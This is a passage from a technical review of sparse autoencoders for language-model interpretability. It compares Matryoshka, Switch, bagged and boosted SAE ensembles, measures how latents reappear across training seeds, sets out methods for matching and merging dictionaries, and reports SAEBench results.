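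However, the first level is a very narrow SAE, so it hedges. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore describe the design as trading absorption for hedging. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the researchers reasoned that the right weight $\beta_m$ could make the two errors cancel. In an artificial example with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave an almost perfect SAE. When the specific features differed in frequency, no single weight suited all of them.

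They then trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2-2B with levels of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents, using ten seeds per setting. Giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one worked better than equal weights or an ordinary SAE on several measures, including splitting and the detection of concepts from a few latents. They could not fully explain why higher weights on the inner levels worked better on another test, which removes a misleading cue from a classifier.

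Like an ordinary wide SAE, a Matryoshka SAE should waste less of its width on duplicates than eight separate SAEs would, but it doesn't remove the reason for training several seeds. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful features appear in every run or at every level of sparsity.

### Switch SAEs

Mudide and colleagues tested a routed design, the Switch SAE, which keeps its small dictionaries separate. A router picks only one dictionary, called an expert, to reconstruct each activation. The expert's latents keep their full strength, unlike those in a bagged ensemble. Mudide and colleagues found the latents as interpretable as those of other designs.

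The division can still affect which concepts the experts learn. If activations containing a concept such as French go to different experts, each of those experts needs its own latent for it. This is a likely reason for the near-copies in Switch SAEs, and a researcher looking for French may have to collect latents from several experts. Each expert is also narrow, so hedging is a risk, though perhaps a smaller one than in an ordinary SAE of the same width if the router gives each expert a limited range of text with fewer features to represent.

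### What a mix of widths adds

How much a second SAE of the same width adds when only the seed differs varies. In the review draft of Leask and colleagues' paper, 94% of latents in GPT-2 SAEs with 3,072 latents had a close match in an SAE of the same width with another seed, so a second copy added few new directions. By contrast, doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 produced a dictionary in which 43% of latents were new. Seeds can matter much more at large widths, as Paulo and Belrose found with SAEs of 131,000 latents. Even there, a second copy is just as prone to feature hedging or absorption.

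The compute needed to train eight SAEs with $m$ latents each can instead train a mix of widths, such as one with $4m$, one with $2m$ and two with $m$. The narrow SAEs are more likely to have general latents that miss few examples. The widest is more likely to have specific latents, such as those for individual chemical elements that Templeton and colleagues found only in their larger SAEs. Comparing widths can also expose errors. If a narrow SAE's "starts with S" latent fires on "short" and a wide SAE's does not, researchers can check whether absorption is the cause.

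The best width also depends on the concept. In the review draft, a single latent's accuracy at detecting a known property, such as the sentiment of a review, rose with width on some of the eight datasets tested but not on others. A researcher with models of several widths can choose the best latent for each concept, but should check its accuracy on labels that weren't used to choose it, because picking the highest score from several candidates will overstate the accuracy.

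For this purpose, the researcher doesn't have to combine the outputs. A plain average would dilute the specific latents that only the wide SAE has, and stacking would give most of the weight to whichever SAE reconstructs best. If a single model is necessary, stitching is more natural, since it adds missing latents and replaces overlapping ones. Gadgil and colleagues leave ensembles of different designs, including Matryoshka and Switch SAEs, to future work.

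Boosting may provide some of the same range with SAEs of equal width. In Gadgil and colleagues' example from Pythia-160M, a latent in the first SAE fired on programming terms in general, and one in the last SAE fired on particular terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". But they give only one pair of latents for each language model, and in the Gemma pair, the latent from the later SAE is not clearly more specific.

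## What different seeds find and how to merge their dictionaries

SAEs of the same width can contain different latents because they started from different random weights. A researcher who has trained eight of them can look for the latents that recur across runs and build one new SAE from those. The new SAE draws on all eight runs without the duplicate latents found in a bagged ensemble. To build it, the researcher first has to decide when two latents count as the same.

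### Matching latents between SAEs

The order of the latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so latent 500 in one SAE has no special connection with latent 500 in another. Researchers usually compare decoder vectors by cosine similarity and count two latents as a match at 0.7 or above. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees between the vectors, but random directions in 768 dimensions hardly ever come that close.

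Nearest matching pairs each latent with the most similar latent in the other SAE, even if several latents end up with the same partner. One-to-one matching gives every latent a different partner, and uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose SAE A has two latents with these cosines to the latents of SAE B:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
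| A2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Nearest matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, so both count as found again. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because 0.9 + 0.4 is more than 0.3 + 0.8, and A2 then falls short of the threshold. The two rules give different results when an SAE contains near-duplicates. In practice the difference is small. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports a 98% overlap between the sets of latents that the two rules matched.

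A decoder vector shows what a latent writes but not when it fires, which depends on the encoder. Paulo and Belrose therefore ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

### How much two seeds share

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of an MLP (a block of neurons inside one layer) in Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. By the strict rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents, compared with 30% for the wider SAEs on Llama 3 8B. Most latents had either a close partner or a very poor one, with few in between.

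With seven more seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each new SAE, only about 1% would remain unmatched ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). The chance of a match must therefore vary widely between latents, with some appearing in nearly every SAE and others in almost none. The curve Paulo and Belrose fitted to these shares levels off above zero, which suggests that some latents would stay unmatched however many seeds one trained, although nine seeds are few for such an extrapolation.

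Latents that more SAEs shared tended to be easier to describe, but some unshared latents were also easy to describe. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted where it fired with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on short strings of characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second SAE could easily have missed the citation latent.

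### Reappearance across 96 seeds

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* follows individual latents through many more runs. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active per token. All 96 saw the same billion tokens in the same order, so only their initial weights differed. The reappearance probability of a latent is the chance that an SAE trained with another seed contains a match for it. To estimate it, one compares the latent's decoder vector $d_i$ with the dictionaries of $N$ other SAEs:

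$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a decoder vector at cosine} \ge 0.7 \text{ to } d_i}{N}$$

The average was about 0.75, though few latents were close to it. The researchers call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About half of the latents were stable, and 8% to 10% were unstable.

Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, which did little harm. The researchers tested this by setting randomly chosen latents to zero. Because unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones), the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to make the comparison fair.

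Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. Descriptions of unstable latents mostly concern spelling, such as "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of these descriptions and in 11% of those for stable latents. Stable latents more often fired on phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related words. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

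As a group, however, the unstable latents cover similar main directions from seed to seed, and their decoder vectors spread over fewer dimensions than those of stable latents. A synthetic experiment shows how this could happen. The researchers created 80 features pointing in all directions of a 32-dimensional space and 20 more confined to a single plane. SAEs found the 80 with nearly every seed, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each seed produced a different set of directions for the plane.

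### Why one study finds 42% and the other 75%

An average reappearance probability of 0.75 means that two SAEs share 75% of their latents on average, which is comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. Much of the gap probably comes from the matching rule, since requiring the encoders to match too can make a large difference. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) scored the same Pythia-70M SAEs with and without this requirement. With ordinary training, up to 10% of the latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but fewer than 2% passed the stricter rule that includes the encoder. One-to-one matching cannot explain the gap, because both studies found that it hardly changes the result.

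Paulo and Belrose's SAEs also had twice as many latents and read the output of an MLP instead of the residual stream. They trained on eight times as many tokens, but this would have narrowed the gap, because longer training increases the overlap.

The choice of language model is a less likely reason. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, the model that Paulo and Belrose used. Their one-to-one decoder matches had an average cosine similarity of about 0.80, and 83% of the pairs were above 0.58. They chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so these figures are closer to a best case than a typical one.

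Matching latents by their decoder vectors is enough to find duplicates in a pooled dictionary. Someone who wants to reuse one SAE's labels in another should also require the encoders to agree, because a label describes when a latent fires.

### What changes the overlap

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that SAE training was robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier such studies used smaller SAEs, and ReLU instead of TopK, and both differences affect how robust training is to the seed. In their own tests on GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did.

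*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* gives these figures for SAEs with 16,384 latents on the same layer of GPT-2:

| SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The ReLU SAE was by far the most reproducible but had the least accurate reconstruction. Among TopK SAEs, allowing more active latents improved reconstruction but reduced the stable share, which agrees with Paulo and Belrose's results.

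The evidence on width is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their latents. In the later study, quadrupling the width to 65,536 reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but increased it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Song and colleagues' synthetic tests show that an SAE can be too wide or too narrow. With 160 latents for 80 true features, the SAE represented the features well (average cosine 0.95), but two runs agreed less closely (0.77) because several latents could represent the same feature, and which ones did varied between runs. With 80 latents for 800 features, the average cosine was 0.75 with the true features and 0.60 between runs.

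Longer training reduces the unstable share, up to a point. On GPT-2, the share levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. The effect is larger with small amounts of data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on between 5 million and 50 million activations from Gemma 2-2B with one trained on 500 million. At 25 million, reconstruction was already close to that of the largest run. But for a variant of the TopK SAE, only 2% of latents passed the strict matching rule at 5 million activations, and 29% at 50 million. Even these shares may overstate how reproducible the latents are across seeds. In two of the paper's three example pairs, both latents have the same index number, which would be a remarkable coincidence unless the runs started from the same weights. Training more seeds on less data each could therefore give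 accurate reconstructions from latents that are much less reproducible.

Changing the training objective can also increase the overlap. When Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on the squared weights, the share of live latents that passed the strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%, but about 90% of the latents died. With 40 active latents per token, the SAE kept 1,699 of its 16,384 latents, so the number of shared latents grew much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller effective width, but they did not train an ordinary SAE of that size to check.

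*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each activation, an older technique called sparse coding. Averaged over four language and vision models, matched decoder vectors had a cosine of 0.84. This was 17.6% higher than the average of six SAE designs but only 1.9% higher than the best of them, and the method takes more compute to train. Duplicate latents can inflate a consistency score, so the full method includes a penalty on similar latents. Removing the penalty on Pythia-160M raised consistency slightly, from 0.81 to 0.84, but more than 3,000 of the 12,288 latents were then near-duplicates.

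### Whether a match does the same job

A researcher may want to replace a latent with its match, for example to remove the same concept using another SAE. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on two models that turn images into vectors. Li removed a latent's contribution from one layer, separately removed the contribution of its match in an SAE trained with another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the first latent.

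Between 12% and 70% of one-to-one matches passed, depending on the model, layer and width. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, only a fifth of the pairs had encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7, and 41% of those still failed. The SAEs were small and trained on 4,000 images, so the percentages may not apply to language models.

The reason for many of the failures does apply, because it is a matter of geometry. Let $c$ be the cosine between the two decoder vectors, $\rho$ the cosine between the latents' values across tokens, and $s$ the ratio of their overall strengths. At the layer where the edit takes place, the squared difference between the two contributions, relative to the first, is

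$$1 + s^2 - 2\,s\,c\,\rho$$

If two latents always fire together and equally strongly but have a decoder cosine of 0.7, the expression equals 0.6, which exceeds Li's limit of 0.25 (one half squared). The most favourable ratio of strengths reduces the expression to $1 - (c\rho)^2$, so a pair still needs $c\rho$ of at least 0.87 to stay within the limit at that layer. A threshold of 0.7 is enough to identify related latents, but too loose for exchanging them.

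Latents can also be unreliable within a single SAE. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, added adjectives to short prompts, such as changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel". This changed the set of active latents much more than it changed the meaning. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one would expect the latents for "shovel" to stay active on that word. Combining seeds would not solve this, because the problem is how an SAE responds to context.

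### Predicting stability from one run

Training many SAEs to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) predicted stability from six statistics available from a single run, including how often a latent fires and how strongly. They trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M and used the matches between them to label latents as stable or unstable. Their classifier ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% using firing frequency alone and 50% by guessing. The task was somewhat easier than it would be in practice, because they left out latents that reappeared in only one of the other two SAEs.

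The best single predictor was crowding, meaning the average cosine between a latent's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded latents were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, possibly because crowded regions contain concepts important enough for every run to produce several latents for them. The classifier also worked on two larger Pythia models without retraining. On GPT-2 it did worse than chance until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics for that model, and then it reached 77%.

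About 64% of the latents were stable when 64 were active per token. Jedryszek and Crook had found decoder matches for fewer than 10% of latents at the same layer of the same model, so their weight penalty may have improved on an unusually poor baseline.

A researcher could use such a classifier to decide which latents of an existing SAE to label first, but would still need to train SAEs with more seeds to find the latents it missed.

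### Building the merged SAE

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes a way to merge SAEs that differ only in their seed:

1. Collect the decoder vectors of all the SAEs and scale each to length one.
2. Go through them in order, and keep a vector only if its cosine with every vector kept so far is below 0.7.
3. Estimate the reappearance probability of each remaining latent from the same set of SAEs.
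4. Keep the most stable latents, up to the width of one original SAE.
5. Use their decoder vectors to start a new SAE, and train it briefly.

The third and fourth steps are necessary because removing duplicates leaves a pool in which unstable latents are heavily over-represented. Suppose eight SAEs have 16,384 latents each, of which half are stable and 10% are unstable. After duplicates are removed, the pool contains about 8,000 stable latents, because the copies collapse into one, and up to 13,000 unstable latents, because almost none have copies.

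Eight seeds are enough to tell the two extremes apart, but not to rank latents precisely. With seven other SAEs, the estimate for a latent with a true probability of 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 0.19. This matters less because few latents are in the middle of the range. In the GPT-2 experiment, a modest number of source SAEs was enough to fill the new dictionary mostly with stable latents.

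The final training took only about 2 million tokens, compared with a billion for each source SAE. The merged SAE then explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the least stable latents did worse than one that started from random weights and trained for the same 2 million tokens. On four tests from *SAEBench*, the merged SAE had mixed results:

| Test (higher is better) | Ordinary SAE | Merged SAE |
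|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Predicting where latents fire from their descriptions | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a misleading cue from a classifier | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Affecting one class without affecting others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The merged SAE is therefore more reproducible with little loss of quality, at least on this one layer of GPT-2. It also takes no more compute to run, or work to label, than an ordinary SAE. Finding duplicates among eight dictionaries of this size takes about a hundred-thousandth of the arithmetic used to train them. But the eight source SAEs still have to be trained, and the researchers did not compare the merged SAE with an expanded SAE that used as much compute in total. An expanded SAE would have eight times as many latents, including some for rarer concepts that the merged SAE leaves out.

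The result of the second step depends on the order of the latents. Suppose latent B has a cosine of 0.75 with both A and C, while A and C have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. The step drops only B if A comes first, but drops both A and C if B comes first. Clustering all the vectors before choosing among them would reduce this dependence.

Older methods do cluster components from different runs. Independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals such as overlapping voices, can also give different answers from different starting points. A tool called ICASSO runs the analysis many times, clusters the resulting components and keeps the most central member of each cluster. Consensus non-negative matrix factorisation, which biologists use to find groups of genes that are active together, also clusters components from many runs, but it discards those with no close neighbours and takes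 the median of each remaining cluster. Song and colleagues took their SAE consistency score from independent component analysis.

### What averaging the copies gains

The procedure above keeps the first copy of each latent and discards the rest. Averaging the copies could give a more accurate direction. Suppose $J$ SAEs each have a copy $v_j$ of the same latent, all of length one, and every pair has cosine $r$. One can write each copy as a shared direction $u$ plus a deviation $e_j$ of its own:

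$$v_j = \sqrt{r}\,u + \sqrt{1-r}\,e_j$$

Here $u$ and all the $e_j$ have length one and are at right angles to one another. Adding up the copies gives a vector with a component of $J\sqrt{r}$ along $u$ and a squared length of $J + J(J-1)r$. Dividing the component by the length gives the cosine between the average and the shared direction:

$$\cos(\bar{v}, u) = \sqrt{\frac{Jr}{1 + (J-1)r}}$$

| Cosine between copies | One copy | Two averaged | Four averaged | Eight averaged |
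|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.816 | 0.894 | 0.943 |
| 0.8 | 0.894 | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.985 |
| 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.993 | 0.997 |

When the cosine between copies is 0.8, a single copy has 20% of its squared length outside the shared direction, while the average of eight has only 3%. Most of that improvement comes from the first few copies, and averaging helps little when the copies are already nearly identical.

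After averaging, the researcher has to scale the vector back to length one and retrain the encoder, since the average of eight encoders may fire at the wrong times. The calculation also assumes the deviations are unrelated. If four of the eight copies have absorbed part of another concept and the other four have not, the average contains half of the unwanted part. Treating the two groups as separate latents would then be better.

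Seeds can agree on a wrong direction, as they do when hedging gives every narrow SAE the same mixture of features. Agreement between seeds is still useful evidence. In synthetic tests by Choi and colleagues, a dictionary's consistency between seeds correlated at 0.90 with how well it recovered the true features, although they caution that consistency doesn't prove recovery. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports that 200 SAEs trained on synthetic data with nested features all ended in the same kind of wrong solution. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the typical latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest true feature.

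### A latent that only one seed finds

The citation latent that Paulo and Belrose found in one SAE but not in the other might be noise, a rare concept or one of several ways to describe the same subspace. A good description does not rule out noise. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tests this on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. SAEs trained on its activations had very few stable latents, but many of their latents still had descriptions that predicted where they fired.

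However, noise cannot be the whole explanation. During the brief final training of the merged SAE of stable latents, some latents moved towards directions with lower reappearance probabilities. This suggests that such directions help with reconstruction, even if each contributes little.

Rarity accounts for some of the instability. In Song and colleagues' SAEs, latents that fired at most about twice per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their match from another seed, compared with 0.96 for latents that fired more than about 27,000 times per million. But Lim and colleagues found that firing frequency alone was a weak predictor of stability, so many rare latents must be stable and many common ones unstable. If the citation latent is real but rare, SAEs trained on text with many more legal citations should find it more often. A researcher could test this with a few extra seeds.

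The third explanation has good support for unstable latents as a group, but it is hard to confirm for any one of them. On GPT-2, the unstable latents spread over the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions. A random direction would have around 60% of its squared length in a subspace of that size, so a latent lying mostly inside it is only weak evidence for the explanation. Lim and colleagues also found that matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, so a match is usually the same latent and not just a nearby direction in a shared subspace.

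If a latent is one of several ways to describe a subspace, a combination of latents from another seed might replace it. Li tested this by fitting a weighted sum of all the latents in the second SAE. In each setting, hundreds of latents had no strong match, and the sum reproduced the effect of removing the original for at most 11 of them. This is evidence against the subspace explanation for those image models, but it isn't decisive, because a weighted sum that can reproduce a latent's direction may still not reproduce when it fires.

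Keeping only the most stable latents discards all three kinds. That is reasonable for a general-purpose dictionary, since unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and prediction. It is riskier for someone looking for a rare but important behaviour, such as deception. They should keep the unstable latents in a separate list and check the promising ones against labelled examples.

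## Testing the combined model on practical tasks

Duplicate latents do little harm to reconstruction, but they can ruin a task in which a researcher uses or deletes a fixed number of latents. Gadgil and colleagues tested their ensembles on four practical tasks from SAEBench. Bagging was often the best way to find one latent for a known concept, but it did very badly on one of the tasks that involve deleting latents. Boosting avoided that failure, though many of its leads over the expanded SAE were within the margins of error.

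### Detecting a concept with one latent

The first task measures how well a single latent recognises a labelled concept. The researcher averages each latent's values over all the tokens of a text and picks the latent whose average differs most between texts with and without the concept. A simple classifier (logistic regression) then learns to recognise the concept from that latent alone. The table gives its accuracy on new texts, in percent, with 95% margins over five runs:

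| Language model and concept | Base SAE | Expanded SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M: sentiment of reviews | 61.8 ± 3.0 | 60.0 ± 3.2 | 63.1 ± 3.6 | 62.4 ± 3.7 |
| Pythia-70M: programming language | 71.1 ± 2.0 | 68.2 ± 2.5 | 71.5 ± 1.2 | 68.2 ± 2.1 |
| Pythia-70M: news topic | 73.3 ± 2.1 | 74.6 ± 2.1 | 74.2 ± 3.7 | 75.9 ± 2.1 |
| Pythia-70M: human language | 93.8 ± 1.6 | 94.2 ± 0.9 | 94.3 ± 1.6 | 92.0 ± 1.5 |
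| Pythia-160M: sentiment of reviews | 66.3 ± 0.9 | 63.6 ± 0.7 | 70.2 ± 2.7 | 66.3 ± 1.3 |
| Pythia-160M: programming language | 77.7 ± 3.2 | 74.0 ± 5.9 | 81.3 ± 0.2 | 76.2 ± 2.9 |
| Pythia-160M: news topic | 81.0 ± 0.9 | 82.6 ± 0.3 | 81.9 ± 1.2 | 79.8 ± 3.2 |
| Pythia-160M: human language | 93.8 ± 1.2 | 94.2 ± 0.5 | 94.5 ± 0.2 | 93.9 ± 0.8 |
| Gemma 2-2B: sentiment of reviews | 79.7 ± 5.8 | 78.6 ± 9.1 | 88.3 ± 2.9 | 81.6 ± 5.3 |
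| Gemma 2-2B: programming language | 66.6 ± 2.3 | 67.6 ± 1.1 | 69.1 ± 0.5 | 69.2 ± 0.4 |
| Gemma 2-2B: news topic | 82.8 ± 2.7 | 81.1 ± 2.6 | 86.3 ± 0.9 | 82.8 ± 3.9 |
| Gemma 2-2B: human language | 83.5 ± 4.7 | 73.8 ± 0.3 | 87.9 ± 0.8 | 86.7 ± 0.3 |

Bagging had a higher average than the expanded SAE in 10 of the 12 rows, but their intervals are separate in only four. Bagging led by almost 10 points on sentiment for Gemma, but the intervals overlap because the expanded SAE's results varied so much between runs. The clearest win is on human languages for Gemma, 87.9% against 73.8%. Intervals can overlap slightly even when a difference is real, so four is a cautious count.

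For this task, the bagged ensemble is just a pool of eight base SAEs from which to pick a latent, so bagging's gain doesn't come from averaging. A researcher could pick from the same eight SAEs without combining their outputs. The expanded SAE has as many latents to choose from, yet on Gemma it did worse than a single base SAE on three of the four concepts, possibly because it split general concepts among several latents.

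### Using several latents

If the classifier may use five latents, bagging loses its advantage. These are the results on Pythia-70M:

| Concept | Base SAE | Expanded SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 70.2 ± 1.5 | 70.3 ± 0.5 | 68.9 ± 1.5 | 70.8 ± 1.6 |
| Programming language | 80.5 ± 0.4 | 78.6 ± 1.2 | 72.8 ± 0.5 | 79.5 ± 1.6 |
| News topic | 85.1 ± 0.5 | 86.2 ± 1.1 | 78.3 ± 2.3 | 86.3 ± 0.8 |
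| Human language | 98.1 ± 0.3 | 98.6 ± 0.1 | 95.2 ± 0.4 | 98.8 ± 0.0 |

On programming languages, the four extra latents added 9.4 points for the base SAE but only 1.3 for bagging, probably because most of bagging's extra latents were copies of its first. With two latents, boosting already had higher averages than bagging, though all four pairs of intervals overlap. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that boosting's latents are often too specific to detect a general concept alone but can do so together.

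### Removing a gender cue

In the second task, spurious correlation removal, a classifier learns to tell two professions apart from a biased set of biographies. If all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, the classifier partly learns gender. The researcher deletes the 20 latents that most affect a separate gender classifier, then tests the profession classifier on a balanced set. Karvonen and colleagues define the score as

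$$\frac{A_{\text{deleted}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where $A_{\text{biased}}$ is the accuracy before the deletion, $A_{\text{deleted}}$ is the accuracy after it, and $A_{\text{balanced}}$ is that of a classifier trained on balanced data. A score of 1 means that the deletion worked as well as balanced training, and a negative score means that it made the classifier worse.

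| Language model and professions | Base SAE | Expanded SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M: professor, nurse | 0.039 ± 0.008 | 0.047 ± 0.014 | 0.021 ± 0.003 | 0.066 ± 0.016 |
| Pythia-70M: architect, journalist | 0.004 ± 0.006 | 0.006 ± 0.005 | 0.004 ± 0.001 | 0.013 ± 0.011 |
| Pythia-70M: surgeon, psychologist | 0.027 ± 0.006 | 0.037 ± 0.009 | 0.014 ± 0.002 | 0.045 ± 0.014 |
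| Pythia-70M: attorney, teacher | 0.017 ± 0.003 | 0.021 ± 0.007 | 0.003 ± 0.005 | 0.029 ± 0.003 |
| Pythia-160M: professor, nurse | 0.63 ± 0.13 | 0.56 ± 0.10 | 0.70 ± 0.01 | 0.78 ± 0.04 |
| Pythia-160M: architect, journalist | 0.49 ± 0.13 | 0.70 ± 0.09 | 0.77 ± 0.00 | 0.80 ± 0.05 |
| Pythia-160M: surgeon, psychologist | 0.54 ± 0.26 | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 0.71 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.11 |
| Pythia-160M: attorney, teacher | 0.32 ± 0.11 | 0.36 ± 0.05 | 0.41 ± 0.00 | 0.34 ± 0.03 |
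| Gemma 2-2B: professor, nurse | 0.41 ± 0.01 | 0.15 ± 0.13 | 0.42 ± 0.14 | 0.59 ± 0.04 |
| Gemma 2-2B: architect, journalist | −0.39 ± 0.12 | −0.34 ± 0.18 | −0.26 ± 0.03 | −0.53 ± 0.16 |
| Gemma 2-2B: surgeon, psychologist | 0.21 ± 0.12 | 0.29 ± 0.11 | 0.12 ± 0.06 | 0.42 ± 0.18 |
| Gemma 2-2B: attorney, teacher | −0.13 ± 0.14 | −0.25 ± 0.27 | −0.10 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |

Boosting had the highest average in 10 of the 12 rows, but its interval overlaps the expanded SAE's in all but three. It also did the most damage of any option, with architects and journalists on Gemma. No option achieved much on Pythia-70M, where the best score was 7% of the possible improvement.

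### Affecting one class and no other

The third task, targeted probe perturbation, uses texts from several classes, with a separate classifier for each. The researcher deletes the latents most relevant to one class and measures how far every classifier's accuracy falls. The score is the average fall for the targeted class minus the average fall for the others:

| Language model | Base SAE | Expanded SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
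|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.016 ± 0.002 | 0.015 ± 0.001 | 0.008 ± 0.000 | 0.019 ± 0.001 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.264 ± 0.015 | 0.289 ± 0.014 | 0.016 ± 0.001 | 0.270 ± 0.013 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.096 ± 0.016 | 0.138 ± 0.010 | 0.016 ± 0.001 | 0.117 ± 0.007 |

Bagging collapsed on the two larger models. The expanded SAE did best on both, and on Gemma its lead over boosting exceeds the margins.

### Why deleting latents from a bagged ensemble does so little

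Gadgil and colleagues blame duplicate latents. Suppose each concept has eight copies in the ensemble, one in each SAE. The copies have similar effects, so they rank close together, and the top 20 latents cover only two or three concepts instead of the 20 they would cover in a single SAE without duplicates. Removing 20 concepts from the ensemble would require deleting 160 latents.

Dividing by eight would weaken the deletion even if the top 20 latents were all different. Each one makes only an eighth of its original contribution, so deleting all 20 removes 12.5% of what it would at full strength. Bagging's scores on the third task were 17% of the base SAE's on Gemma, 6% on Pythia-160M and 46% on Pythia-70M. Accuracy need not fall in proportion to the amount deleted, so these scores match the 12.5% figure only roughly.

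RAVEL, the fourth task, gives some support to this explanation. It tests whether changing latents can make a language model output that Paris is in Japan while still outputting that Parisians speak French. An automatic procedure learns which latents to change, with no limit on how many, so it can change all eight copies together. Bagging scored highest on Gemma (0.763, against 0.747 for the expanded SAE and 0.752 for boosting). On the smaller models, all the options scored within 0.005 of each other. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that RAVEL scores generally rise with L0, and bagging had far more active latents on Gemma.

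The gender results fit less well, since bagging had a higher average than the expanded SAE on three of the four pairs for both Pythia-160M and Gemma. Perhaps a few latents, such as ones for "he" and "she", encoded most of the gender cue, so a weak deletion was enough. A weak deletion also does less harm where deleting latents makes the classifier worse, as happened with architects and journalists on Gemma.

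### Finding the duplicates and merging them

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, also look for duplicates among the decoder vectors, mainly at a cosine similarity of 0.7. They argue that encoders are less useful for this, partly because training already discourages duplicate encoders within one SAE. If two latents always fire together at the same strength, one latent that writes the sum of their decoder vectors gives the same reconstruction with a smaller sparsity penalty. Training does not discourage duplicates across the eight SAEs, because each is trained separately.

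Two latents can have similar decoder vectors and still fire on different tokens. Zhang and Wang describe a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M in which one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder vectors had a cosine of 0.74, but in the test sample the first latent fired 316 times, the second 57 times, and both together only seven times. Across the SAEs Zhang and Wang examined, 21.5% of pairs with similar decoder vectors fired mostly on different tokens. A researcher who wants to remove a direction should delete latents with similar decoder vectors together, but should merge them into one only if they also fire on the same tokens.

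Merging should return the score on the third task to roughly the base SAE's level, 0.096 on Gemma. If all eight SAEs have a concept, the merged latent has its full strength, so deleting 20 latents removes 20 concepts and a five-latent classifier gets five different pieces of information. If the score stayed near 0.016, duplicates and dilution would not be the cause of the low score. A concept found by only three of the eight SAEs would still have just three eighths of its strength, unless the researcher retrained the merged SAE. Gadgil and colleagues did not try merging. The merged SAE for GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* scored slightly below an ordinary SAE on the third task, so merging avoided a large drop but did not improve the score.

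### One answer from the ensemble or an average of eight

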